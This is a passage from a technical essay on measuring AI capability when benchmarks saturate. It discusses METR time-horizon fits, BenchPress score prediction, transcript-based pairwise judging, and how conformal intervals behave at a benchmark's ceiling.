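| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 2.5 to 10.3 | 3.5 |

Six of the seven new estimates fall inside the old 95% intervals. Because both the old and new estimates contain noise, a new estimate would fall inside the old interval only about 83% of the time if the two came from independent and equally precise sets of tasks. The rate should be higher here because the two suites shared 155 tasks, although METR had revised some of them. Seven models are too few to show whether the intervals are too narrow. The comparison is also very weak evidence about upper limits for the strongest models, since only Opus 4.5 was near the upper end of the old suite.

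### How much depends on the shape of the curve

Critics object that the upper end depends on the assumed curve where the data are thinnest. METR's own March note is good evidence for this, since it says that without tasks longer than 30 hours, the right-hand tail of the curve is "not meaningfully constrained". When METR experimentally replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved its record.

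Results on easy tasks affect the conclusion about the hardest tasks because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy ones. A few careless failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which extends the curve further to the right. An earlier note by METR (2026) describes the reverse effect, in which better performance on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon, because two parameters cannot fit both ends of the curve separately. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* gives an example from a weaker model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

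The March note also tests other reasonable choices on Opus 4.6:

| Choice | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Other curves | up to 35% lower |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correcting for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks and noise correction together | 5 h 20 min |

METR replies that such choices generally leave the estimate inside the interval, and that the selection of tasks, which the bootstrap takes into account, matters more. This is fair for each choice alone. But when the note combines two defensible choices, private tasks and the noise correction, four different curves give horizons between 5 h 9 min and 5 h 36 min, a range that extends below the interval's lower end of about 5 h 18 min.

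The reply proves less about the upper end than it seems to. Most of the alternatives lower the estimate, so they give no sign that 66 hours is too low. But they all use the same tasks, so they cannot show how the model would perform on tasks longer than 30 hours.

Another answer from modellers is to learn the shape of the curve from weaker models. These models fail most of the long tasks, so the data cover both the top and the bottom of their curves. METR tested this by predicting each model's results on task families it had left out of the fit. A single slope for all models predicted better than a separate slope for each.

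Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, extend the idea using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replace the straight line between log time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined segments, and require all the models to share it. Their fuller version, an item response model, also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and accounts for similarity between an AI model's repeated runs on a task. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

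Both versions scored better on average than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. The spline is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI models. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

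For several models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, the spline changed the estimate substantially, and some of the new values lie outside METR's 95% intervals. A bootstrap interval can therefore miss the error from a wrong curve even where the suite has plenty of tasks, as it does in that range. For the strongest models, the straight line and the splines nearly coincide, which supports METR's estimates within the range of its tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may not follow the same line, since their difficulty could rise unusually slowly or steeply. The type of spline they use continues as a straight line past the last task, so its agreement with METR's curve there would come from the method.

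The line could plausibly flatten because, as Cotra observes, people can usually divide a month-long software project into smaller pieces, which is much harder with a one-hour task. If every large project could be divided cleanly, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Difficulty would then stop rising with human time, and a small gain in ability could raise a model's horizon from 80 hours to infinity. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on large projects benefit from understanding the whole. Still, an upper limit in hours could be badly wrong even if the corresponding limit on the ability scale was nearly right.

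Errors in the human times affect the whole curve. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that treating these times as uncertain widened the intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's correction for noisy times would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, so two plausible corrections move horizons in opposite directions. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3.

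The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This is unsurprising, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same number does not change their growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned more skilled people to harder tasks, which could change the growth rate. The past trend also gives only weak support for a prior on future models. In Moss (2026), *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four trend models fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

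### Why conformal calibration cannot repair the upper end

To use the fitted curve as the predictor in a conformal method, an evaluator needs the curve's past errors, and computing those errors requires true abilities, which nobody observes. A later and better test gives a reasonable substitute for the true ability of a model in the middle of a test's range, but for a model at the ceiling, the evaluator still has only a lower limit on ability.

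METR's seven pairs of estimates can illustrate the method, with the old estimate as the prediction, the new one as the outcome, and the factor between them as the error. From smallest to largest, the factors are about 1.07, 1.11, 1.17, 1.29, 1.54, 1.55 and 2.36. For 80% coverage, k is ⌈8 × 0.8⌉ = 7, so the conformal interval runs from the old estimate divided by the seventh factor, 2.36, to the old estimate multiplied by it. For an old estimate of 100 minutes, the interval is 42 to 236 minutes. Seven cases are too few for a finite 90% interval.

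Even the 80% interval covers only the estimate from the new suite, not the true horizon. It also assumes exchangeability, although the two oldest models' estimates fell while all the newer ones rose. If one of the seven models had succeeded on every task in the new suite, its outcome would have been infinite, and under the counting rule the upper end of the interval would have been infinite too.

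The evaluator could replace the infinite outcome with the model's ability as estimated from a fitted curve and a prior. The calibration errors would then measure how well one fitted value predicts another. If the curve underestimated every model at the ceiling by the same amount, the errors could all be small, but the interval could still miss the true ability of every such model. The formal guarantee would still hold, but only for the fitted values.

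Leaving out the models at the ceiling does not help either. The remaining models are weaker, and the data give precise estimates of their abilities, so their errors may be much smaller than the errors for models at the ceiling.

Evaluators can recover the missing outcomes by running the old models on harder tasks, but only while those models are still available. Any model that fails some of the harder tasks then has a finite ability estimate. In January, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its original data, partly because some of the others were no longer public.

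## The view that other evidence about the model fills the gap

A ceiling hides differences between models on one benchmark, but it doesn't affect a model's results on other tests or how the model solved the items. Two students with full marks on an exam may have very different grades in other subjects, and one may have proved in four lines what took the other three pages. Proponents of this view use such evidence to predict how a model at the ceiling would do on harder tasks, and they check these predictions against past models.

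The type of evidence determines what can be estimated. Scores on other benchmarks can predict a model's success rate on a harder benchmark. Transcripts of its reasoning, actions and answers can help to place it on an ability scale with no upper limit.

### How BenchPress predicts missing scores

A model at the ceiling of one test usually has lower scores on others. Epoch AI combines such scores into one capability number per model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, describe each model in more detail. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Developers report only some benchmarks for each model, so the 2,604 scores filled just 23.3% of the table. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the rest:

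1. Convert each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)). This logit transform stretches both ends of the scale, so the step from 98% to 99% becomes as large as the step from 50% to 67%.
2. Rescale the converted scores on each benchmark to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. Predict each score as the sum of a general level, an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and a correction u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. The two u values belong to the model and the two v values to the benchmark.
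4. Choose the u and v values that best reproduce the known scores, with a small penalty for large values.
5. Reverse the first two steps to get a predicted percentage.

Statisticians call this matrix completion. The table of corrections has rank 2, so two numbers per model and two per benchmark determine every entry. The main pattern in the completed table is general capability, and every benchmark depends on it in the same direction. A weaker pattern separates coding and long-document benchmarks from those for competition mathematics and web research.

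The best argument for rank 2 is that it predicted hidden scores more accurately than higher ranks did. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no missing scores. But these parts were small. The one with the most benchmarks covered 13 benchmarks but only six models, and two factors can fairly easily explain most of the variation among so few models.

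*Certifiable Evaluation* gives a theoretical minimum for the number of tests. If scores depend on r separate capabilities plus noise, a benchmark with fewer than r tasks cannot give a useful interval for an unseen task. A saturated test contributes little towards this minimum because a perfect score sets only a lower limit on the model's capability. If two capabilities determine performance, an evaluator therefore needs at least two tests that the model partly fails and that draw on the two capabilities in different proportions.

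### Accuracy on hidden scores and new models

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points. Predicting each benchmark's average for every model gave a median error of about 10 points. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's error was 4.4 points.

A stricter test covered 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November. For each one, BenchPress could learn only from models released earlier and from one, five or ten of the new model's own scores. The table gives the median errors in points for all 27 models and for three of them individually.

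| Scores revealed | All 27 models | Grok 3 Beta (21 scores) | GPT-5 (67 scores) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (79 scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 9.2 | 14.0 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |

The last row makes BenchPress look more accurate than it is, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos count each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. For Grok 3 Beta, ten of the 21 errors are therefore zero, and the median is the smallest of the other 11. Half of the 27 models have 34 scores or fewer. When ten of 34 scores are revealed, the reported median is about the 31st percentile of the prediction errors on the other 24. Ten zeros matter less for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have many more scores, so their errors of four to six points are a better guide to accuracy. Knowing five scores instead of one still improves the predictions a great deal, and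 the zeros explain little of that improvement.

### What the BenchPress intervals cover

BenchPress builds its intervals with the version of conformal prediction that divides each error by an estimate of its likely size, r. A small model estimates r from how much several prediction methods disagree and how much related data the table contains. Calibration finds the 90th percentile of |error|/r among other hidden scores. The interval extends above and below the prediction by this percentile multiplied by the new case's r.

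The resulting 90% intervals are 27.0 points wide, compared with 19.6 points at 80% and 35.4 points at 95%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report empirical coverage only for 80% intervals, in a separate experiment on 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each. Coverage was between 79.8% and 80.0%. As the number of known scores on a benchmark rose from five to 20, the median interval width fell from 32.3 to 23.0 points.

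These intervals cover a recorded score on another benchmark, not the underlying capability. The recorded score depends on how a developer or leaderboard ran the test, and changing only the harness can move it by more than five points. An interval can still be informative if the other benchmark is hard. For example, a 27-point interval around a prediction of 40% rules out scores above 53.5%. The same width around a prediction of 97% gives a range from 83.5% to the ceiling, which rules out little of interest and doesn't show how the model would do on harder tasks.

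Perfect scores cause a problem in the first step because the logit of 100% is infinite. BenchPress moves these scores slightly below 100%, by an amount the paper does not specify. The amount matters because 99.9% becomes 6.9 on the transformed scale, while 99.99% becomes 9.2. The released data give GPT-5.2 a score of 100% on AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics test. By the exact method for perfect scores, the true success rate could be as low as 90.5%, or about 2.3 on the transformed scale. BenchPress treats the adjusted score as an exact measurement, although the evidence supports only a lower limit. A censored version could fix this by penalising predictions for perfect scores only when they are too low.

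Saturated benchmarks may also look easier to predict than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found smaller errors for models with high scores and on benchmarks where models' scores were close together, but no clear link between a benchmark's typical score and the error in points (p = 0.054, against a threshold of 0.01). At the ceiling, a predictor that gives every strong model 99% will rarely be wrong by more than a point or two, whatever those models could do on harder items. The paper does not report coverage separately for saturated benchmarks or for the 27 new models, so the overall coverage of 80% doesn't show that the intervals work for either.

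### Estimating ability from solved items

If a model is at the ceiling of every relevant test, its other scores no longer help. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether transcripts of correctly solved items still reveal differences in ability. Its researchers simulated saturation with past models, which allowed them to check the predictions:

1. Group models by the half-year of their release. The reference models come from one half-year and the target models from the next.
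2. Call an item saturated if the three strongest reference models all solve it.
3. Estimate every model's ability from the remaining, harder items with item response theory, and treat this estimate as the truth.
4. Predict each target model's ability from transcripts of saturated items that it solved, using the reference models' transcripts and abilities for calibration.

The predictor receives only correct answers, so it cannot use accuracy. The main test covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, with 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers compared four methods with a baseline that assigns every target the average ability of the reference models.

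| Method | Evidence used | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No transcripts | 1.37 |
| Transcript features | Length, number of tool calls, and rates of words that express doubt or checking | 0.86 |
| Transcript embeddings | A numerical representation of the text | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | A judge model's rating of each transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | A judge model's choice of which of two transcripts came from the more capable model | 0.26 |

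Pairwise judging had a squared error of 0.26, which was 5.3 times lower than the baseline's. Its typical error was about 0.5 units of ability, compared with 1.2 for the baseline.

To turn the judge's choices into an ability, the researchers count how often it prefers model A to model B. With W wins in N comparisons, they compute

ℓ = log((W + 1)/(N − W + 1)),

and assume that ℓ = g(θ_A − θ_B), where θ is ability. They estimate the judge's sensitivity g from comparisons between reference models of known ability. Suppose g is 0.8 and the judge prefers a new model to a reference model of ability 0.5 in 30 of 40 comparisons. Then ℓ is log(31/11) ≈ 1.04, which puts the new model about 1.3 units above the reference, at 1.8. The final estimate averages many such comparisons and pulls the result towards the reference models' mean.

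The judge's preferences can reach a ceiling too. If the new model wins all 40 comparisons, this calculation puts it 4.6 units above the reference. If it wins all 200 comparisons, the calculation puts it 6.6 units above. The difference comes only from the number of comparisons. Again, we know only that a model that always wins is better than the reference. The formula gives a finite number because it adds one to both W and N − W.

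### How strong the transcript evidence is

The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress between one half-year and the next. In coding, the study's own ability estimates from all items average 0.31 for the late-2025 models and 1.33 for the early-2026 models. On these figures, the difference accounts for about 90% of the baseline's squared error. A forecaster could have cut the error about eightfold, without using any transcripts, by assuming that the previous half-year's gain of about 1.2 units would repeat. Pairwise judging did better still for the early-2026 models, reducing the error fifteenfold on the harder items.

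Trend forecasts aren't reliable either. In mathematics, the average gain fell from about 1.1 units to about 0.4, so a forecast that repeated the earlier gain would have done worse than the baseline. Pairwise judging also had a larger error than the baseline in that period, at 0.57 compared with 0.41.

The researchers repeated the test on earlier models in science and mathematics, where they had data back to 2024. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods, three in mathematics (early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026) and one in science (late 2024). Two of the four were virtual ties. In the main test, pairwise judging had the lowest error in all four domains, but once the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the predictions, its advantage over the baseline was significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Agents work through many steps in these two domains, and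 their transcripts can differ greatly even when every agent succeeds.

The simulated saturation was also milder than a real ceiling, because weaker models could still fail items that the three strongest reference models had solved. When the researchers kept only items that every reference and target model had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline error. It rose to only 19% in coding but reached 118% in science, which is worse than having no transcripts.

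Access to the model's reasoning also matters. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the transcripts, errors more than tripled in coding, cybersecurity and science. Many developers of closed models don't publish the reasoning, so the researchers tested six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in coding with the reasoning hidden for every model. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six, so the remaining text and actions still contained useful evidence.

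### Why the study's uncertainty estimate is not conformal

The researchers also computed a probability distribution for each prediction. They left out one reference model at a time, recalibrated the method on the others and predicted the missing model's ability. They then centered a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution and is often used for small samples, on each new prediction and set its width using s, the root mean square of the prediction errors. They used these distributions to compare methods and did not report how often intervals based on them contained the true ability.

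A t interval and a conformal interval differ greatly when there are only seven or eight reference models. Eight errors are enough to compute a 99% t interval, which extends 3.5s on either side of the prediction, where s is the estimated standard deviation of the prediction error. Split conformal prediction with eight calibration errors cannot give finite limits at any coverage above 8/9, or about 89%. The t interval reaches higher coverage by assuming a shape for the tails of the error distribution, and eight errors are too few to test that assumption well.

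The errors used to compute s may also be too small. They come from reference models from a single half-year, while the targets are newer and usually stronger. The researchers also chose the judge with the lowest leave-one-out error from three candidates, then computed s from those same errors. A judge whose errors were low by chance would therefore make the fit look better and the distribution narrower.

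### Building a conformal interval from either signal

An evaluator could use BenchPress or a transcript judge as the predictor f in split conformal prediction. For a new model at the ceiling of an old test, the procedure would be:

1. Find past models that also reached the ceiling of the old test and later took a harder one.
2. For each of them, compute f from the evidence that was available before the harder test.
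3. Compute the errors from the results on the harder test, and use them to set an upper limit for the new model in the usual way.

In an invented example, an evaluator has 19 such models and wants 90% coverage, so k is 18. The 18th smallest error is 11 percentage points, so f's prediction was too low by more than that for at most one model. If f predicts a success rate of 40% for the new model on the harder test, the upper limit is 51%.

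The third step needs results from a harder test because scores on the old test cannot show whether f is accurate above the ceiling. Suppose the old test's ceiling is at 150 and f predicts abilities of 160 and 170 for two models. A second predictor agrees with f up to 150 but triples any distance above it, so it predicts 180 and 210. Both fit the recorded scores equally well, because both correctly imply that the two models reach the ceiling. Calibrating on the old scores would therefore give both the same errors, although their upper limits for a new model could differ by dozens of points.

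The transcript study met this requirement because the researchers had measured its reference models' abilities on items that the models could still fail. An evaluator whose benchmark is saturated has no such items left and must find them elsewhere. If capability means ability on an unbounded scale, the counting rule also allows only one of the 19 models to reach the harder test's ceiling.

Critics can object that anyone who has a harder test should give it to the new model instead of predicting the result. This objection is strong when the test is quick and inexpensive to run, since a direct result is more reliable than a prediction. Prediction is more useful when the harder test takes weeks of expert time, or when developers need a rough answer for many versions of a model during training. Evaluators can also combine prediction with direct testing. *CollabEval* (2026) predicts a new model's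 results on individual prompts from the results of related models. It then runs the new model on some of the prompts to correct the bias in these predictions and obtain confidence intervals with statistical guarantees. This method reduces how much of a harder test evaluators need to run, but someone still has to write the test.

### When training methods change

Every predictor of this kind assumes that the evidence relates to capability in the same way for new models as for old ones. A change in training can alter that relationship without visibly changing a score that is already at the ceiling.

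This happened in early 2025, when developers introduced models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. In mathematics, pairwise judging had a squared error of 0.24 for the three target models without reasoning training and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. It underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, which is the dangerous direction of error for a safety evaluator. On an item response curve with a slope of 1, an underestimate of 2.5 units means predicting a 50% success rate on tasks that the model completes 92% of the time.

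The unfamiliar reasoning text explained only part of the error. When the researchers hid it from the judge, the error fell to 3.37, still far above the error for the other models. An example from a later period suggests that the judge's evidence can be superficial. Two models correctly answered a physics question, and the judge preferred the one that gave a fuller derivation, but did not detect a false statement in that derivation. A developer who trained a strong model to answer briefly could make it look weaker to such a judge.

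Defenders can point out that greater ability alone did not cause the failures. In the main test, the error of pairwise judging did not increase as target models moved further above the strongest reference model. The error did depend on the time between reference and target models. In science, the error for early-2026 models was 0.25 with reference models from the previous half-year and 10.39 with models from 2023. With the reference models fixed, predictions were worse for targets two periods away than for targets one period away, whether older or newer. This pattern suggests that pairwise judging requires reference models that work in a similar way to the target, and that frequent recalibration would help.

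BenchPress also depends on having results from models similar to the target. Its errors grew when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the models whose results most resembled the target's, or trained it only on the oldest third of the table. They say predicting a clearly stronger model from weaker models alone is outside the problem BenchPress addresses. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found the same weakness in methods that predict a full benchmark score from a small part of the benchmark. These methods work best among similar models and become much less accurate at the frontier, where evaluators most need them.

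However, a few direct results from a new model can limit the error. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the first reasoning models in the BenchPress table. With five of its own scores revealed, the median prediction error was 7.2 points, compared with 4.8 for the typical model in the test. This increase was much milder than the judge's failure in mathematics, probably because the new model's own scores already reflected the change in training. A model at the ceiling of every available test has no such scores.

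Disagreement among predictors can give some warning that a prediction is unreliable. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only the 20% of predictions with the highest estimated reliability, the median error fell from 4.6 to 1.8 points. But predictors that learned from the same past models can all agree and still be wrong about a new kind of model. Recalibration solves this only after evaluators have tested enough models of the new kind on harder tasks.

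## How the position of the ceiling changes what an interval says

The ceiling of a saturated benchmark can be high in two senses, and whether a high ceiling helps evaluators depends on which one applies. It may be near the top of the score scale, for example at 98 out of 100 because two answer keys are wrong. Or it may be near the top of the range of abilities among the tested models, so that few of them reach it. A benchmark can have either property without the other. Almost every current model might reach a ceiling of 98 on a school arithmetic test, while only one in a hundred reaches a ceiling of 60 on a set of research problems with many faulty items.

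The share of models at the ceiling determines whether a conformal upper limit is finite. The ceiling's position on the score scale mainly affects how wide an interval looks, and width is a poor measure of how much an evaluator can learn from an interval.

### One interval, many widths

Suppose capability means a success rate p, and an evaluator's interval for p runs from 98% to 100%. The interval is two percentage points wide, but on the logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), it runs from 3.89 to infinity. An interval from 48% to 50% is also two points wide, but only 0.08 wide on the logit scale.

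Coverage is the same on both scales. A strictly increasing change of scale g preserves order, so Y lies between L and U exactly when g(Y) lies between g(L) and g(U). Angelopoulos and colleagues give the corresponding rule for the ranks that conformal prediction uses. Transforming every value in a list and then taking the k-th smallest gives the same result as taking the k-th smallest value and then transforming it.

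The interval also depends on the units the evaluator chooses for measuring calibration errors. Suppose the error q that sets a 90% interval is 4 when the evaluator measures errors in percentage points and 0.8 on the logit scale.

| Predicted success rate | Interval from errors in points | Interval from errors on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% to 54% | 31% to 69% |
| 97% | 93% to 100% | 93.6% to 98.6% |

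Both methods guarantee 90% coverage. The logit version gives a narrower interval near the top and a much wider one in the middle. Its upper end stays below 100% whenever q is finite, so the interval excludes the possibility that the model never fails.

Liu and colleagues describe the smallest valid prediction set as intuitively the most informative, but which set is smallest depends on the scale. In their results for IT job adverts, Manchester's 90% interval for annual pay runs from £17,000 to £156,000, and London's is about £26,000 wider. On the logarithmic scale they used for the calculation, however, Manchester's interval is wider, because its upper end is 9.2 times its lower end, compared with 8.2 times in London.

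### The missing unit of capability

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no agreed unit of AI capability. If so, evaluators cannot express every interval's width in the same unit. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a rise of one point on a benchmark may be a small or a large gain in capability. Benchmark scores usually put models in roughly the right order, and Lewis thinks they support little more than that.

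The last two percentage points before 100% can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the task. Lewis suggests that almost all of an autopilot's value may come from eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative, and going from 98% to 100% would add little.

Fitted ability scales don't solve the problem, because their distances depend on the link function, the assumed curve that turns ability minus difficulty into an expected score. Lewis cites a comparison between two link functions for the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logistic curve and a straight line cut off at both ends. They fit the benchmark data almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868, but give very different distances near the top. The step from 98% to 99.9% is 77% as large as the step from 50% to 98% on the logistic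 curve, but 4% as large on the straight line. If researchers stop assuming that all benchmarks share one curve, the data determine ability only up to a monotone change of scale, so they give the order of the models but not the distances between them.

Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis doubts that they are proportional to capability. The 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. In minutes, this increase exceeds all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5, but it is 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six from GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) to Opus 4.5. The choice of unit also changes the shape of an interval. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 extends eight times as far above the estimate as below it in hours, but only about twice as far in doublings.

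A reader of *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objected in the LessWrong comments that taking the logarithm of the time horizon turns the trend into a straight line. Lewis replied that a convenient graph doesn't show whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. This seems right, and it applies equally to intervals, because an interval can look symmetrical or short on a scale that isn't the one that matters.

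Lewis accepts that some scales are more sensible than others, since people can often tell which of two gaps is larger. Few would doubt, for example, that the gap between a child and a mathematics student is larger than the gap between two students with similar marks. These judgements can rule out absurd scales, but they are too rough to settle whether the gap between 98% and 100% is small.

### When a shorter interval is worse

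Even on a fixed scale, when two methods both have the right coverage, the one with shorter intervals can be worse. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two doctors predicting recovery times with 60% coverage. In past data, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years". Bob tells three-quarters of patients, chosen at random, "zero to five years" and tells the others that they will recover immediately. Bob's intervals are right for 0.75 × 80% = 60% of patients, the same as Alice's, and average 3.75 years instead of four, but a quarter of his patients get a useless answer.

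The same trick works with conformal intervals. In a simulation with a 90% target, Min and colleagues gave 4% of cases a zero-length interval and slightly raised the coverage level for the others. Average length fell from 22.9 to 22.6, while coverage stayed at about 91%. To detect such tricks, they propose measuring interval stability, which is how much the interval for the same case varies when the analyst reruns the method.

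If a tenth of models reach a benchmark's ceiling c, an evaluator can report the single point c for each of them and still have 90% marginal coverage, provided that every other interval contains the model's true capability. The average width is finite and may be small, although without further assumptions the interval for a model at the ceiling should extend to infinity. The method therefore fails for the models that the evaluator is most likely to be worried about. A stability check would miss this failure because the method gives the same model the same interval every time.

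### Four positions among the tested models

An advantage of a ceiling near the top of the models' range of ability is that fewer calibration models have an unknown upper limit. In an invented example, an evaluator has 99 calibration models with normally distributed abilities, measured in standard deviations from the average. The evaluator has no information that distinguishes the models in advance, so the predictor estimates every model's ability as zero, and each model's error equals its ability.

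By the counting rule, a one-sided 90% upper limit is finite if at most nine of the 99 models are at the ceiling. An equal-tailed 90% interval allows a 5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end is finite only if at most four models are at the ceiling. The table uses the expected number of models at each ceiling, rounded to a whole number, and its limits are approximate.

| Position of ceiling | Ability at ceiling | Models at ceiling | One-sided 90% upper limit | Equal-tailed 90% interval |
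|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 0.84 | 20 | infinite | −1.64 to infinity |
| 90th percentile | 1.28 | 10 | infinite | −1.64 to infinity |
| 95th percentile | 1.64 | 5 | 1.28 | −1.64 to infinity |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 1 | 1.28 | −1.64 to 1.64 |

As the ceiling rises, the interval's upper limit stays infinite until few enough models are at the ceiling, then drops in a single step to a finite value and stays there. The one-sided limit is the 90th smallest ability, so once the benchmark can measure that ability, raising the ceiling further doesn't change the limit.

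Near the boundary, whether a limit is finite depends on which models the evaluator happens to have. With the ceiling at the 90th percentile, there is a 46% chance that nine or fewer are at the ceiling, which makes the one-sided limit finite. With the ceiling at the 95th percentile, the chance of being finite is 97% for the one-sided limit but only 44% for the upper end of the equal-tailed interval.

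All the finite limits in the table are below the ceiling, which is a serious weakness. This must happen when the predictor treats every model alike, because each finite limit is then one of the measured abilities. The limit of 1.28 is a reasonable forecast for a model that has not taken the test, but it is wrong for every model that reaches a ceiling of 1.64.

A better predictor can put the upper limit above the ceiling. Suppose the predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with true ability, the errors are normal, and the ceiling is at the 95th percentile. Then q is about 0.9, so a model with a predicted ability of 1.5 has an upper limit of about 2.4. Such limits would contain the true ability of about 93% of all models, but only about 62% of those at the ceiling. Even the 62% depends on abilities being normally distributed beyond the ceiling, which we cannot confirm from the recorded scores.

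An evaluator can also raise the ceiling's percentile without changing the test by adding weak models to the calibration set. If ten of 99 models are at the ceiling, the one-sided limit is infinite. Adding 100 weak models makes it finite, because a set of 199 can have up to 19 models at the ceiling before the limit becomes infinite. But the evaluator has learned nothing new about strong models, and the guarantee now applies to a new model drawn from a mostly weak population.

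### Ties and excess coverage

When several models have the same recorded score, intervals for recorded scores can cover more often than the stated rate, because a new case counts as covered even if its error only equals the k-th smallest calibration error. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, the list 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 has a 10% quantile of 1, but 40% of its entries are at or below 1.

They prove that coverage is at most

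k/(n + 1) + ε,

where ε is the probability that the new case's error equals at least one calibration error. Without ties, ε is zero, and coverage is exactly k/(n + 1).

In the example with 99 models, k/(n + 1) is 90%, so the upper limit for the next recorded score is the 90th smallest score. If the ceiling is at the 80th or 90th percentile and the expected number of models reach it, this limit equals the ceiling. Coverage is then 100%, because the benchmark cannot record a higher score. With a higher ceiling, the 90th smallest score is below the ceiling, and coverage is about 90%.

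A good predictor can cause the same problem. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) describes classifiers whose error measure is zero whenever their top answer is correct. If such a classifier's accuracy exceeds the target coverage, the calibrated limit is zero and coverage equals its accuracy. If a predictor gives every strong model a predicted score of 100%, and 97% of them reach it, a 90% interval will usually shrink to the single point 100% and contain 97% of recorded scores.

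Intervals can have high coverage of recorded scores and still miss the underlying capability. In the earlier example of ten nearly perfect models, the intervals usually missed the true rate, but an evaluator who checked only the recorded scores would have thought them cautious.

Ties also make it harder to compare methods. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) points out that one method's intervals may be wider than another's only because ties or rounding gave them extra coverage. Its experiments use a randomised cut-off, an idea from Vovk and co-workers, to bring coverage back to the target. For example, if 20% of models are at the ceiling, an interval that includes the ceiling covers every recorded score, and one that stops just below it covers 80%. Choosing between them with a coin toss gives 90% coverage.

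Randomised tie-breaking would be a poor choice for a capability evaluation. Half of the reports would state that the new model will fall short of the ceiling purely because of a coin toss, and the same model could get a different report if the coin were tossed again. Min and colleagues do not regard randomised tie-breaking as a trick like Bob's, but they want researchers to disclose the variation it adds. A simpler solution is to keep the extra coverage and report the ceiling share beside it.

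### What the interval rules out

Changing the scale changes an interval's width but not its position relative to a threshold. If a threshold T is above the interval's upper end U, then g(T) is above g(U) for every increasing function g. This suggests a test of informativeness that works on any scale. Before the evaluation, the evaluator lists the capability levels at which a decision would change. These levels divide the possible values into bands, and after the evaluation, the evaluator checks which bands the interval excludes.

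Suppose a developer will release a model normally if its ability is below 1, add safeguards if it is between 1 and 2, and withhold the model if it is above 2. All three outcomes were possible before the test.

| Interval for ability | Width | Decisions still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.10 | normal release, safeguards |
| 1.1 to 1.9 | 0.80 | safeguards |
| 1.64 to infinity | infinite | safeguards, withholding |
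| 2.33 to infinity | infinite | withholding |

The developer can decide from the last interval, even though it is infinitely wide, but not from the very narrow first one. Regardless of the score scale, a ceiling at 2.33 is much more useful with these thresholds than one at 1.64, because a model that reaches 2.33 has certainly passed both.

By the same test, an interval from 98% to 100% is informative for a buyer who needs a success rate of at least 95% and thought before the evaluation that the model might fall short, but not for someone who needs 99.99% and already knew that the rate was above 98%. Lewis similarly advises arguing about specific questions in their own units where possible. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking milestones instead of combining them into one number.

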